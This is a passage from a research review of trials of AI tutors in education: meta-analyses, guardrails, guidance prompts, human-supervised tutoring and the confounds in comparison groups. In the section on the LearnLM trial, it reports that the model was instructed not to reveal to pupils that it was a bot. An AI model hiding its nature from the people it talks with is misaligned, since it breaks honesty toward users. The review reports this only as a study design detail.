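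Practice time may also matter. Liu and colleagues fixed the number of practice problems and let people work at their own pace, so copying answers could shorten the practice. The losses they found may reflect both less time on fractions and less learning per minute. The Middlebury design rules out a difference in practice time. The Middlebury students could also win money for correct answers, while the online participants could not.

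Walker and colleagues suggest that how students use AI could explain why college students in some recent studies gained from ordinary chatbots while the Turkish students lost. They add that the evidence is exploratory, and that differences in tools, tasks and students could also explain the difference in results. In one of the studies that found gains, by Anand and Idan (2026), students who were better at prompting the AI and checking its output learned the most. None of these experiments varied the task, the time limit and the incentives separately, so the explanations remain guesses.

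### An average over 14 studies

Contractor and Reyes also pooled the results of 14 earlier experiments, not including their own, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD on unassisted tests, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. They included only studies that randomly assigned at least 50 students and compared AI with no AI, rather than with an alternative such as a human tutor or prepared hints. Students had to take the outcome test without AI, and the report had to contain enough information to calculate an effect in SD and its uncertainty.

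The individual estimates range from −0.19 SD, for the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial, to +0.86 SD, for students who followed a structured set of prompts in a trial by Hou and colleagues (2026) with 95 undergraduates studying construction engineering. Students in that trial who used the same assistant without that structure gained 0.09 SD. In an experiment at the University of Nottingham, Franco and colleagues (2026) had 572 students learn some Esperanto and found no significant effect of ChatGPT, with or without written advice on using it to learn.

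The studies also differ in length and in what the AI did. The Nottingham students had about 35 minutes of lesson and practice, while classes in a Sierra Leone trial had an AI tool for half of their weekly maths lessons over eight weeks, and their scores rose by 0.26 SD. Some trials used ordinary ChatGPT and others used tutors with guardrails. Most tested students only at the end of the intervention, but Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) tested them again a week later. In their trial, 69 children and teenagers learned to program over ten sessions. Those with an AI code generator did much better during training (1.67 SD), about the same on an immediate test without it (−0.05 SD), and possibly better at modifying code a week later (0.41 SD).

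The average comes from a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from study to study and estimates the mean of those effects. The interval from 0.08 to 0.29 shows the uncertainty in that mean. It isn't a range in which a new tool's effect will probably fall, and several of the tools in the pool had effects outside it.

Pooling can also hide losses. Each study enters the average once, so the researchers first combined the results for different tools within a study, giving more weight to the more precise ones. For the Turkish trial, this combines the plain chatbot's loss and the guarded tutor's near-zero result into about −0.06 SD. The entry rules exclude other losses. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't qualify because their participants came from the general public. A Brazilian trial by Barcaui (2025) is also missing from the 14, although Walker and colleagues include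 it in their review. Undergraduates in that trial prepared a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test.

### Averages that mix outcomes

Other meta-analyses report much larger benefits. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) combined 132 effects from 36 studies of university students and found an average effect of 0.50 SD. It lists six earlier meta-analyses whose average effects on learning or achievement range from 0.39 to 0.86.

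Fan and colleagues included studies that compared students with and without generative AI on any measurable learning outcome. Their 132 effects include exam scores, experts' ratings of projects, and students' ratings of their own motivation and confidence. The review did not require random assignment, or that students work without AI when researchers measured the outcome, so these averages do not isolate the effect of AI assistance on what students can do unassisted.

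In the Munich trial, ChatGPT's effect was 1.10 SD on the programming exercise and −0.01 SD on the knowledge test. A meta-analysis that averaged these effects would report a benefit of about 0.55 SD, which is half the effect on the program students handed in and far more than the effect on what they knew. Adding more studies of the same kind would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't show how much of the benefit remains when students no longer have the AI.

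Sorting the outcomes by subject matter doesn't solve this. Fan and colleagues report a separate average of 0.36 SD for what they call attainments, which include exam and writing scores. But this category doesn't distinguish scores on essays written with AI from scores on essays written without it, and the two Middlebury essays included one of each.

In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) also criticize this literature for loosely defined treatments, unsuitable or poorly described comparison groups, and outcomes with no clear link to lasting learning. They conclude that nobody can yet confidently attribute the reported gains to ChatGPT, and that the average gains may be too high or too low. For example, if the ChatGPT group also gets a new kind of lesson, the lesson could have caused the gains. Alyssa Lawson and colleagues checked for this problem in the studies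 behind two meta-analyses and found that most had not given the two groups comparable teaching, according to NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado.

In April 2026, a journal retracted a widely read meta-analysis by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan, according to the paper's *Retraction Note*. A preprint that reanalysed it, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, had already found that the apparent benefit did not survive a correction for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones. This bias could also inflate the 0.19 SD average, since using an unassisted test does not prevent it. The three estimates above 0.5 SD in that pool all come from trials with fewer than 200 students, a pattern that would arise if small trials with disappointing results tended to go unpublished.

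## Trials of different ways of helping

Developers can't learn how a tutor should help from the average effect of having AI compared with not having it. Researchers test this by giving every group the AI and varying what it does, when students can use it, or what advice students get about using it. These trials only partly support one interpretation of the Turkish trial, which is that guardrails, such as the refusal of Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo to give answers, determine whether a tutor helps. In one trial that compared ways of helping, the group with unrestricted access did best.

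### When every group has the AI

If one group has an AI tutor and the other has none, the gap in their scores reflects everything that came with the tutor, including the explanations, the chance to copy answers, the laptop, and perhaps the novelty. When both groups use the same model on the same machines, these effects mostly cancel out, and the remaining gap reflects the difference in how the AI helped.

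The cleanest designs change only one thing about how the tutor helps. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes an essay-revision experiment with two chatbots, both of which refused to write or rewrite a student's text. One analysed the student's argument and asked questions chosen to probe it, while the other ran on a single ordinary tutoring prompt. The structured questioning could therefore explain a difference in results, but the refusal to write could not.

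A trial in which every student has the AI can't show whether either version is better than no AI, so the better designs add a group without it. In the Turkish trial, GPT Tutor students scored 0.18 SD higher on the exam than GPT Base students, but nearly all of that gap came from GPT Base students scoring lower than students without AI. In a Berlin experiment, the gap between the two AI groups was about the same size, but both groups scored higher than the students without AI.

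### Reading first or asking at any time

For *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, the Berlin team of Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) registered the prediction that students would learn more if they first had to read on their own than if they could use an AI tutor from the start. They tested this on 334 university students, who spent 25 minutes in a laboratory studying an excerpt from an introductory economics textbook.

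One group had only the text. A second group had the text and the tutor, a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on the course material, for the full 25 minutes. The remaining students read without the tutor for ten minutes and then had it for 15. Nobody could take notes or finish early. Everyone then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the tutor and earned €0.25 per correct answer.

Students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher, which is not distinguishable from zero. The 0.21 SD gap between the two AI groups is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066), so it is weak evidence that unrestricted access is better. It is stronger evidence against the prediction that waiting would help, because the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.42 SD in favour of unrestricted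 access, which almost rules out a benefit from waiting.

Students with unrestricted access to the chatbot read for 5.7 minutes on average before their first question and asked more as time went on. Those who had to wait asked many questions as soon as the chatbot became available, then gradually fewer. The two groups asked similar numbers of questions (6.1 and 7.0), so the delay changed when students got help more than how much they asked for. Fischer and colleagues suggest that students learn more when they can clear up a confusion as it arises. That is plausible, but they tested students only minutes after the session, and the benefits of asking later might have taken longer to appear.

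The students' opinions conflicted with the trial's results. On average, they thought someone should read for about 16 minutes before turning to the tutor. Both AI groups were also about 0.2 SD more confident about their test scores than the text-only group, although only one of them had clearly learned more.

### Advice, prompts and notes

Other researchers left the AI unrestricted and tried to change what students did with it. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two trials in an econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile. All the students could use GPT-UAI, a version of ChatGPT that Gallegos had set up with ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets and past exams. Before the midterm, a random third of the students got three emails encouraging them to try it. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points, from 51%. Midterm grades rose by 0.05 SD, which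 is not distinguishable from zero.

Before the final exam, Gallegos randomized the students again, and half got three emails with prompts to paste into GPT-UAI. One prompt told it to act as a tutor, ask diagnostic questions, lead the student through a problem one step at a time and not give the final answer. Another asked for practice questions without solutions, and the third told GPT-UAI to check its own work. Among the 289 students analysed, those who got the emails scored 0.21 SD higher on the exam, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Their pass rate was about 13 percentage points above the other group's 65%. For the business students, whose exam had two parts, scores rose on questions that required written working but barely changed on multiple-choice questions.

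Gallegos concludes that learning gains come less from adopting the assistant than from guidance on using it. The guidance result is encouraging because three emails cost almost nothing and the exam was a real one. But the trials don't show that adoption has little effect, because the encouragement emails brought so few extra students to GPT-UAI that even a large benefit from using it would hardly have changed the average. The estimated effect of using it is 0.48 SD, with a standard error of 1.04, which is consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm.

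The guidance emails also raised use by the same 11 percentage points, so the gain on the final exam may reflect more use as well as better use. The course coordinators sent the emails in the two days before the exam and named topics to practise, such as probit and logit models, so some students may also have taken them as hints about what the exam would cover.

A trial at Michigan Technological University scripted the conversation more tightly. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, recruited undergraduates with no background in construction and showed them all the same slides. The students then reviewed the material by rereading the slides, by asking a course chatbot whatever they liked, or by giving the same chatbot five set prompts for each topic they chose. The prompts asked for a short explanation, the key points,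 a real-world example, a concept students often confuse with the topic, and the most important misconception.

On open-ended questions, the students with set prompts averaged 12.4 points out of 18, against 10.5 for those who used the chatbot freely and 9.7 for those with slides. The groups did not differ significantly on multiple-choice questions. Contractor and Reyes calculate that the set prompts raised scores by 0.78 SD compared with free use of the chatbot.

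That figure is probably too high. It comes from a test taken straight after the review, and only 95 of the 119 recruits are in the analysis. The team dropped people with incomplete answers, who made up eight of the 37 assigned the set prompts but four of the 37 who asked freely. Some of the less diligent students may have given up on the five-step routine. *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025) reports that a similar idea, a structured ChatGPT interface, made no difference to learning in a graduate robotics course, where students with and without it wrote much the same kinds of prompts.

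Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had secondary-school students study texts by questioning a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both, and tested their retention three days later. Students who took notes, with or without the chatbot, scored higher than those who used only the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes put the gain from adding notes to the chatbot at 0.13 to 0.14 SD, but they point out that students could decide how long to study. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra study time. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) notes that the trial did not compare notes alone with notes plus the chatbot. The results support advising students who use a chatbot to take notes as well, but they don't show whether adding a chatbot helps students who already take notes.

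Contractor and Reyes report that written advice in Franco and colleagues' Nottingham experiment led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but did not raise their exam scores. Better prompting is therefore an uncertain proxy for learning in studies that use it as their main outcome. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), for example, reports a semester-long trial in which brief instruction led programming students to write more learning-oriented prompts.

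### The same chatbot with different problems

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports results for 770 students in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. The chatbot and the instructions were the same for everyone, and only the practice problems differed. The chatbot avoided giving answers until a student had shown substantial effort. Half of the students worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the rest, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem. It estimated what the student knew from how many serious attempts earlier problems had taken and the quality of the student's conversations with the chatbot.

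Students whose problems the algorithm picked scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without devices (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.01 SD). The team equates the average gain with six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion compares results on an exam of the course's own content with a year's progress in much broader skills.

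Both groups completed about the same number of problems. The researchers attribute nearly all of the gain to extra time and attempts, but they caution that they did not randomise effort, so something else could explain both the effort and the scores. Students whose problems the algorithm chose also had more productive conversations with the chatbot, as rated by a language model. The chatbot was the same for both groups, so the better-chosen problems improved how students used it. Because every student had the tutor, the trial can't show how much the tutor contributed.

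### Are guardrails what matters?

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered students towards different uses of the same AI tool. In four of them, students steered towards learning with the AI rather than having it do the work scored higher afterwards. Their list does not include the Berlin experiment, in which the restricted group scored lower. The table adds the Berlin and Taipei experiments. Its last column shows the difference between the two AI groups' scores on a test without AI, and a positive number means the group in the second column scored higher.

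| Trial | More guided or restricted group | Other AI group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school | Hints only; model has the solutions | Full answers on request | +0.18 SD |
| Munich | Hints only | Full answers on request | About zero |
| Berlin | AI after ten minutes of reading | AI throughout | −0.21 SD |
| Chile | Emails with tutoring prompts | No guidance emails | +0.21 SD |
| Michigan | Five set prompts | Free questions | +0.78 SD |
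| Secondary schools (Kreijkes) | AI with note-taking | AI alone | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
| Nottingham | Written advice | No advice | No gain |
| Taipei | Problems chosen for each student | Fixed order of problems | +0.15 SD |

Only the Turkish and Munich trials compared a tutor that withheld finished answers with one that gave them. The Turkish trial found a difference, though the correct solutions in GPT Tutor's prompt might explain it, and the Munich trial found none. The trials in Michigan, Taipei and the secondary schools found gains without varying what the AI would reveal. In Chile, students could tell GPT-UAI to withhold the answer, but they could still ask for it soon afterwards. Guidance in a broad sense often helped, but only one trial supports guardrails in particular.

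The mixed results make more sense if a restriction can both stop students from outsourcing work that would have taught them something and take away help they would have learned from. The Turkish students earned marks for correct practice answers, so they had a reason to want finished solutions. Because the practice problems closely matched the exam, blocking those solutions protected useful practice. The Berlin students had nothing to hand in and earned money only by knowing the material once the chatbot was gone. The delay therefore had little outsourcing to prevent, and mostly kept them from asking questions when they had them.

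The Munich students had a program to hand in, and the hint-only tutor stopped them from outsourcing the work as they could with ChatGPT. But the exercise was so hard that students without AI averaged only 30%, so perhaps students could not have learned much from doing the work that ChatGPT took over. This explanation fits all three trials, but nobody has tested it by varying both the task and the restriction in one experiment.

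Students also differ in how well they can use a tutor. In Berlin, the AI raised scores by 0.50 SD among students who cared less about avoiding boredom during the experiment, and by almost nothing among the rest. Fischer and colleagues treat such subgroup results as suggestive, because the groups are small and the study checked several characteristics. Beginners often don't know what to ask a tutor, and the Michigan prompts may have worked because they supplied the questions.

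A tutor that only withholds help can also fail because students switch off its guardrails. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which half of 885 students did so when they had the option. The paper's own design separates how much of the work the tutor does from how much the learner must decide before getting help. The tutor asks first, gives a stronger hint each time the learner stays stuck, and after a fixed number of rounds makes that one decision for the learner and moves on.

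In the experiment, 131 adults each used this tutor, an unrestricted assistant and a tutor that only asked questions, with a different Python task for each. People had to make as many decisions with the new tutor as with the question-only tutor, but they were less frustrated. The new tutor also gave away the full answer less often, in one in 16 sessions compared with one in six. The experiment measured behaviour and frustration, so a trial with a later unassisted test is still needed to show whether people learn more from the new tutor.

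### Chosen and assigned use

Several of these teams also compared students by how they chose to use the AI. These comparisons are not randomized, though existing logs make them easy to run. Students who ask for explanations may have differed from students who ask for answers before either group used the AI.

At Middlebury, the students who had ChatGPT write their essays differed from those who used it for explanations even before the study session. On a test given beforehand, the seven students in the writing group got 43% of the questions right, compared with 27% for the explanation group. Five of the seven were men, compared with about a quarter of the explanation group. Contractor and Reyes could measure only some differences, and others, such as tiredness or a looming deadline, could matter as much. It is also uncertain which students belong in each group, because a research assistant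 counted seven in the writing group and a language model that read the same conversations counted 18.

The two kinds of comparison gave different results in the Nottingham experiment. Students who pasted heavily into ChatGPT scored below the average of the group without it, but randomly assigning some students advice that reduced pasting did not raise their scores. A school that had seen only the first comparison would have expected the advice to work. The heavy pasters may have been students who would have done badly anyway. The advice may also have mainly reached people whose pasting did little harm, or reduced pasting too little to matter.

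Comparing people who used the AI with people who chose not to can be just as misleading, because people who feel no need for help often don't need it. In one experiment in *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), the six people who ignored the language model they had been given did better than those who used it. The non-users in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment also did better than the users.

The same problem arises when researchers assign the versions but don't do so at random. *StudentBench* (2026) reports on AI tutors for the GRE, a US graduate-school admissions test. Students tutored by Anthropic's Opus 5 improved by 18.8 percentage points on maths questions with a longer, more detailed tutoring prompt, and by 15.3 with a minimal one. For Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, the gains were 19.2 and 14.7. But separate groups of students used the two prompts at different times, so the gap could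 reflect who signed up when, and *StudentBench* presents it as purely descriptive.

Students assigned to receive advice may not follow it, and students in the other group may hear of it. In Chile, 35% of the students in the group not sent guidance emails said they had seen the guidance anyway, about half of them through classmates. This shrinks the difference between the groups, so the 0.21 SD gain probably understates the advice's effect on those who read it. Gallegos uses the random assignment to adjust for who saw the guidance, and estimates the effect of seeing it at 0.39 SD.

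## Trials against classes, human tutors or no extra lessons

At Harvard, physics students who studied a topic with an AI tutor scored 0.63 SD higher than students who studied it in class. In Nigeria, an after-school English programme built around Microsoft's Copilot chatbot raised test scores by 0.31 SD. The larger Harvard effect doesn't show that its tutor taught more, because the trials used different comparison groups. The Harvard tutor was compared with an hour of good teaching on the same topic, and the Nigerian programme with no extra lessons. If the Nigerian comparison students had gone to an ordinary after-school English class, the measured effect would probably have been smaller.

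### An AI tutor instead of a class

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports the Harvard trial, run in autumn 2023 in a physics course for life-science students. The course already used active learning, in which students work on problems with classmates, get feedback from the instructor, and hear short explanations after they have tried the problems. In the University of Virginia's *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics*, a long-time advocate of active learning welcomes this comparison because traditional lectures would have been much easier to beat.

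The trial used a crossover design, in which each of the 194 students got both treatments in turn. In the first week, half of them studied surface tension at home with the tutor while the other half studied it in class. The next week, the groups swapped for a lesson on fluid flow. Differences in ability between the groups matter less than in an ordinary trial, because each student's result with the tutor can be compared with the same student's result in class. Neither method could benefit from an easier topic, because each topic was taught both ways.

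Students worked through the same activities at home as in class. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that Greg Kestin, who taught the course, gave the tutor correct solutions and the feedback notes he planned to use in class. The tutor was prompted to keep replies short and reveal one step at a time. Students could still get the answer by demanding it, so the guardrails were looser than those of GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial.

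Students took a short test before and after each lesson. Scores afterwards averaged 4.4 out of 6 with the tutor and 3.6 in class, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). The claim that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor comes from the medians. Liang's *AI tutoring outperforms active learning* reports medians of 2.75 before the lesson, 4.5 after the tutor and 3.5 after class, which are gains of 1.75 and 0.75 points. The ratio is large partly because the class gained so little on this test. The 0.63 SD figure, which adjusts for students' earlier physics results, comes from the preprint, as quoted in the blog post *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025).

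The other headline finding, that students learned more in less time, is less secure. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor. The class lasted 60 minutes, but nobody measured how much of that time students spent learning. Liang, who works on AI tutors at the company Bloom AI, found in the raw data that times with the tutor ranged from 32 seconds to 211 minutes, so some students had far longer than the class allowed. Kestin and his co-author Kelly Miller consider self-pacing one of the tutor's strengths, which is reasonable, but a recorded lesson or a good textbook would also let students set their own pace.

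The AI group also worked alone, at home and at their own speed, while the class group worked with other people in class at the instructor's speed. Any of these differences could have increased or reduced the measured gain. A third group working at home with the same activities, and with Kestin's solutions and notes on paper, would have shown how much of the gain came from conversation with the AI.

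Liang also asks whether students at home could have used AI on the final quiz, in which case their scores would partly measure assisted performance. KQED reports that proctors supervised the home sessions over Zoom. That makes cheating harder, but proctors can't see everything on a student's screen over Zoom.

Novelty is harder to rule out, since each student had only one lesson with the tutor, about a year after ChatGPT came out. Students said they felt more engaged and motivated than in class, but those feelings could fade over more lessons. Liang notes that students with more experience of ChatGPT gained less. A novelty effect would produce that pattern, but so could other differences between early users and their classmates. Kestin told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report, whose article KQED carried, that he planned to test the tutor over a semester. Barshay adds that the home sessions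 were scheduled, so the trial can't show how often students would have used the tutor on their own.

The trial also had no retention test. In Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn* (October 2025), Kestin said that follow-up research on long-term effects, including retention, was in progress. The crossover design would have made a first check easy. Half the students had learned surface tension from the tutor and the other half fluid flow, so a few questions on each topic in the final exam would have allowed a comparison months later. Revision for the exam would have narrowed any difference, so one that remained would have been impressive.

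Kestin suggests using the tutor to introduce a topic before class, and does not want it to replace classes. Students with weaker backgrounds would then arrive better prepared, and the class could move on to harder problems. That seems sensible, but the trial tested the tutor as a replacement for a class. To test Kestin's proposal, researchers would need to give everyone the class and compare students who prepared with the tutor to those who did the usual reading.

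### Supervised AI, human tutors and written hints

Many developers hope that AI can provide one-to-one tutoring at a lower cost than human tutors. Testing this requires comparing AI with human tutors, as *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) did. LearnLM was a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching, and Eedi is a maths website that many UK schools use in lessons.

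The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. Pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice questions and received help if they got the first question in a unit wrong. The team randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a hint that Eedi's staff had written in advance for that particular wrong answer. The other 74 got a live chat, and at the start of every session the website randomly assigned them to one of two versions. Either a human tutor wrote all the messages, or LearnLM drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs.

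| Share of pupils answering correctly | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The bottom row is the closest to unassisted performance because it covers a question the tutor had not just discussed with the pupil. On the second try at the original question, chatting with either a human tutor or LearnLM beat the hint by more than 25 percentage points. On the next topic, the lead over the hint was 4.5 points for human tutors and 10 for LearnLM. A company that reported only the top row would have made the benefit of tutoring look several times as large as it was one question later.

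LearnLM's 10-point lead over the hints is almost certainly real (the team puts the probability above 99.9%), but some of it may come from extra time on the mistake, since chats presumably took longer than reading a hint. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors is much less certain. Its 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability given the data and the team's model, runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The team calculates a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better, which leaves about one chance in 16 that it was not, so the paper's phrase "a clear advantage" is too strong.

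The human tutors' 4.5-point lead over the hints is also uncertain. The paper gives separate intervals for the two groups, and combining them as if they were independent gives a range of about −1 to +10 points. LearnLM therefore matched or beat tutors who had not clearly beaten a written hint on this measure. One explanation is that Eedi's hints are good, since each addresses the misconception behind a specific wrong answer. Another is that a few minutes of chat about one topic has a limited effect on how students do on the next.

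### What the supervisors contributed

The trial compared teachers who had AI drafts with the same teachers writing alone, and no pupil talked to LearnLM unsupervised. Stanford SCALE's research note *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* nevertheless says the results suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own".

Tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters altered, usually to remove an emoji. They found factual errors in only five drafts. This is good evidence that LearnLM knew the maths and could ask sensible questions about it, but weaker evidence that it could have managed the conversations alone, because a few bad messages can end a conversation. About 44% of the tutors' edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or run out of patience. One tutor described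 stepping in when frustrated pupils "lost complete interest in the question". Without supervisors, some of those pupils might have given up, and nobody knows how that would have affected the 66.2% figure.

Supervision also affects cost, because if a teacher has to read every message, AI saves money only when that teacher can handle more pupils at once. In a survey, 82% of the tutors chose supporting several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. But they switched between supervising and tutoring within the same lesson, so the team could not measure how many more pupils each tutor could handle. A group with unsupervised LearnLM would have shown what the supervisors added. The team left it out for safety, which was easier to justify in early 2025 than it would be now that the trial has found no harmful drafts.

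Pupils knew that their tutors might use AI, but the chat window looked the same in both kinds of session and LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot. This helps in comparing the quality of the messages, but it also means that the results may not carry over to a tutor that pupils know is an AI. With such a tutor, they might feel freer to ask basic questions or less obliged to try.

Each session was randomized separately, so the same pupils experienced both kinds of tutoring, as in the Harvard crossover. This let a small trial detect fairly small differences, but the design can't show what happens to a pupil who has only AI tutoring for a year. The AI sessions may also have improved the human ones, because three of the five tutors the team interviewed had learned something about teaching from LearnLM's drafts. If they used it when working alone, the measured gap between the two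 conditions shrank.

### AI that advises the tutor

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested a tool that students never see. When a student makes a mistake in a text chat, the tutor presses a button and the tool suggests three replies, which the tutor can edit, regenerate or ignore. The researchers had recorded experienced teachers thinking aloud about students' mistakes and used the recordings to shape the suggestions.

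The trial took place in a school district in the southern United States between March and May 2024. It randomly assigned 388 tutors to have the tool and 395 to work without it. Together they taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6. Each session ended with an exit ticket, a short quiz that pupils had to pass before moving to the next lesson. Pupils passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62% of sessions with tutors who didn't. Every pupil had a human tutor, so the difference of four percentage points measures the effect of adding AI advice to human tutoring. It doesn't show how human tutoring, with or without that advice, compares with a chatbot or no tutoring.

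The four-point effect is an intention-to-treat estimate, so it includes sessions in which tutors didn't use the tool. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of using it at 14 points, which implies that tutors used it in about 29% of sessions (4 ÷ 14).

The tool helped the lowest-rated third of tutors most, raising their students' pass rate from 56% to 65%. An automated analysis of the messages showed that tutors with the tool more often asked students to explain their thinking and less often gave generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!" Strong tutors presumably already taught more like this. A company that tested the tool only on its weakest tutors could therefore honestly advertise a nine-point gain, even though the tool might do almost nothing for good tutors.

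The exit ticket is a proxy measure, and the longer-term evidence is weaker. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on the first outcome they had registered, the year-end score on MAP, a standardized maths test. An effect would have been hard to detect, because the study lasted about seven weeks and pupils often got a different tutor each session, so most had some sessions with the tool and some without. The researchers used the link between exit tickets and later test scores to estimate that a full year with the tool might add 0.024 SD. That is small even by Kraft's standards, and it may be too high, because pupils who pass more exit tickets probably do better on maths tests for other reasons. At about $20 per tutor per year, the tool could still be worth buying.

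The uncertainty around the four points may also be larger than it looks. Wang and colleagues randomized tutors but calculated the standard errors as if only sessions between the same tutor and pupil were related, which doesn't fully allow for clustering by tutor. They report that the result holds in several alternative analyses.

### An extra lesson against no extra lesson

The Nigerian trial had the weakest comparison condition. Pupils who lost the lottery for places got no extra lessons, so almost any decent teaching should have produced better results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the after-school programme, which the World Bank ran in Benin City in June and July 2024. Pupils in their first year of senior secondary school practised English with Copilot, which then used GPT-4, following the national curriculum. Jaiyeola, in *AI seen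 reducing students two year work to six weeks*, reports 12 sessions of 90 minutes, with teachers on hand to help. That adds up to 18 hours of extra English in six weeks.

Everyone then took a pen-and-paper test, so the results reflect what they could do without AI. The 0.31 SD gain is for the whole test, which covered AI knowledge and digital skills as well as English, according to a World Bank blog post republished by Human Progress. Pupils who had spent six weeks using a chatbot on a computer were bound to know more about AI and digital skills. The effect on English, which the programme was meant to teach, was 0.23 SD.

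Jaiyeola's article repeats the World Bank's claim that the gain of 0.31 SD equals 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That would be true only if pupils normally gained about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year, so the comparison reflects how little they learn in an ordinary year as well as how much they learned from the programme.

The estimate combines the effects of at least three things: a chatbot that could explain grammar and correct pupils' writing, 18 more hours of English than the comparison group had, and teachers who kept pupils working and helped when they got stuck. The trial can't separate these effects. Copilot added almost nothing if an ordinary after-school class would have raised English scores by 0.20 SD, but it accounted for most of the gain if the class would have raised them by only 0.05 SD.

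The organisers could have separated these effects by adding a group with the same teachers and topics for the same 18 hours, but with textbooks and exercises instead of Copilot. Comparing that group with the Copilot group would show the effect of the AI, and comparing it with the pupils without lessons would show the effect of time and attention. If the organisers also worried that computers alone made pupils keener, they could have added a group that used computers with ordinary language software. Each group costs money and makes the others smaller, so a pilot may reasonably start with the simplest comparison, but it then can't support claims about the AI in particular.

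No group in Nigeria had human tutors without AI, and the Copilot group had teachers in the room. *Some better news for AI tutors as a substitute for human tutors* (2025), a blog post by the economist who wrote about the Harvard preprint, still treats the Nigerian result as good news for replacing human tutors.

The same problem applies to Rori, a maths tutor used over WhatsApp by pupils in Ghana. Henkel and colleagues (2024) report in *Effective and Scalable Math Support* that it raised maths scores by about 0.36 SD. Pupils used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, on top of their usual maths lessons, while comparison schools had only the usual lessons. The Rori pupils therefore got roughly 30 more hours of maths practice, and some of the gain would probably have appeared if they had spent that time on worksheets. The trial also assigned whole schools, only 11 in total,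 so a few unusually good or bad schools could have shifted the result. In the Sierra Leone trial, the AI tool took up part of the existing maths lessons, which makes extra study time a less likely explanation for its gain of 0.26 SD.

The combined estimate of the chatbot's and teachers' effect is the right one for a ministry choosing between running the full Nigerian programme, with both, and running nothing. It doesn't help a ministry that already has money for after-school lessons and must choose between spending it on AI and spending it on more teachers. It could also mislead a ministry that plans to save money by giving students log-ins without teachers.

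A recent American trial of fractions practice shows how extra groups can answer such questions. FutureEd, an education policy centre at Georgetown University, describes four groups of pupils who all practised for 50 minutes during a maths lesson. Half used ordinary educational software and half used the same software with an AI tutor. Within each half, some pupils were assigned a repetition rule: after a mistake, they had to answer three questions in a row correctly on that skill before moving on. Because study time and the underlying software were the same for everyone, the researchers could estimate the effect of the AI, of the rule and of having both. On a test a week later, the group with both did best, and adding the AI alone was not enough. Extra lesson time can't explain that group's lead, but the size of the lead needs confirming because the best result of four usually owes something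 to luck.

### When nobody knows what the others did

Most published comparisons make it hard to tell what the AI was compared with. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happened in the studies behind two ChatGPT meta-analyses. Of the 63 comparisons in one meta-analysis, they could confirm only six in which both groups had similar teaching methods, similar practice for the test and the same study time. For 20, the studies gave little more than a label for the comparison group, such as "lecture method".

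The differences mostly favoured the ChatGPT groups. Teaching methods clearly differed in 19 of the comparisons, and in 18 of those the ChatGPT group had the advantage, such as feedback that the other students got from no one. In seven comparisons, the ChatGPT group could also use ChatGPT on the final test. The reviewers looked at the 27 comparisons in which ChatGPT users scored higher on a direct, unaided test of learning, and could confirm that the groups matched on all three points in only one. Eleven clearly did not match, and the other 15 gave too little information to tell.

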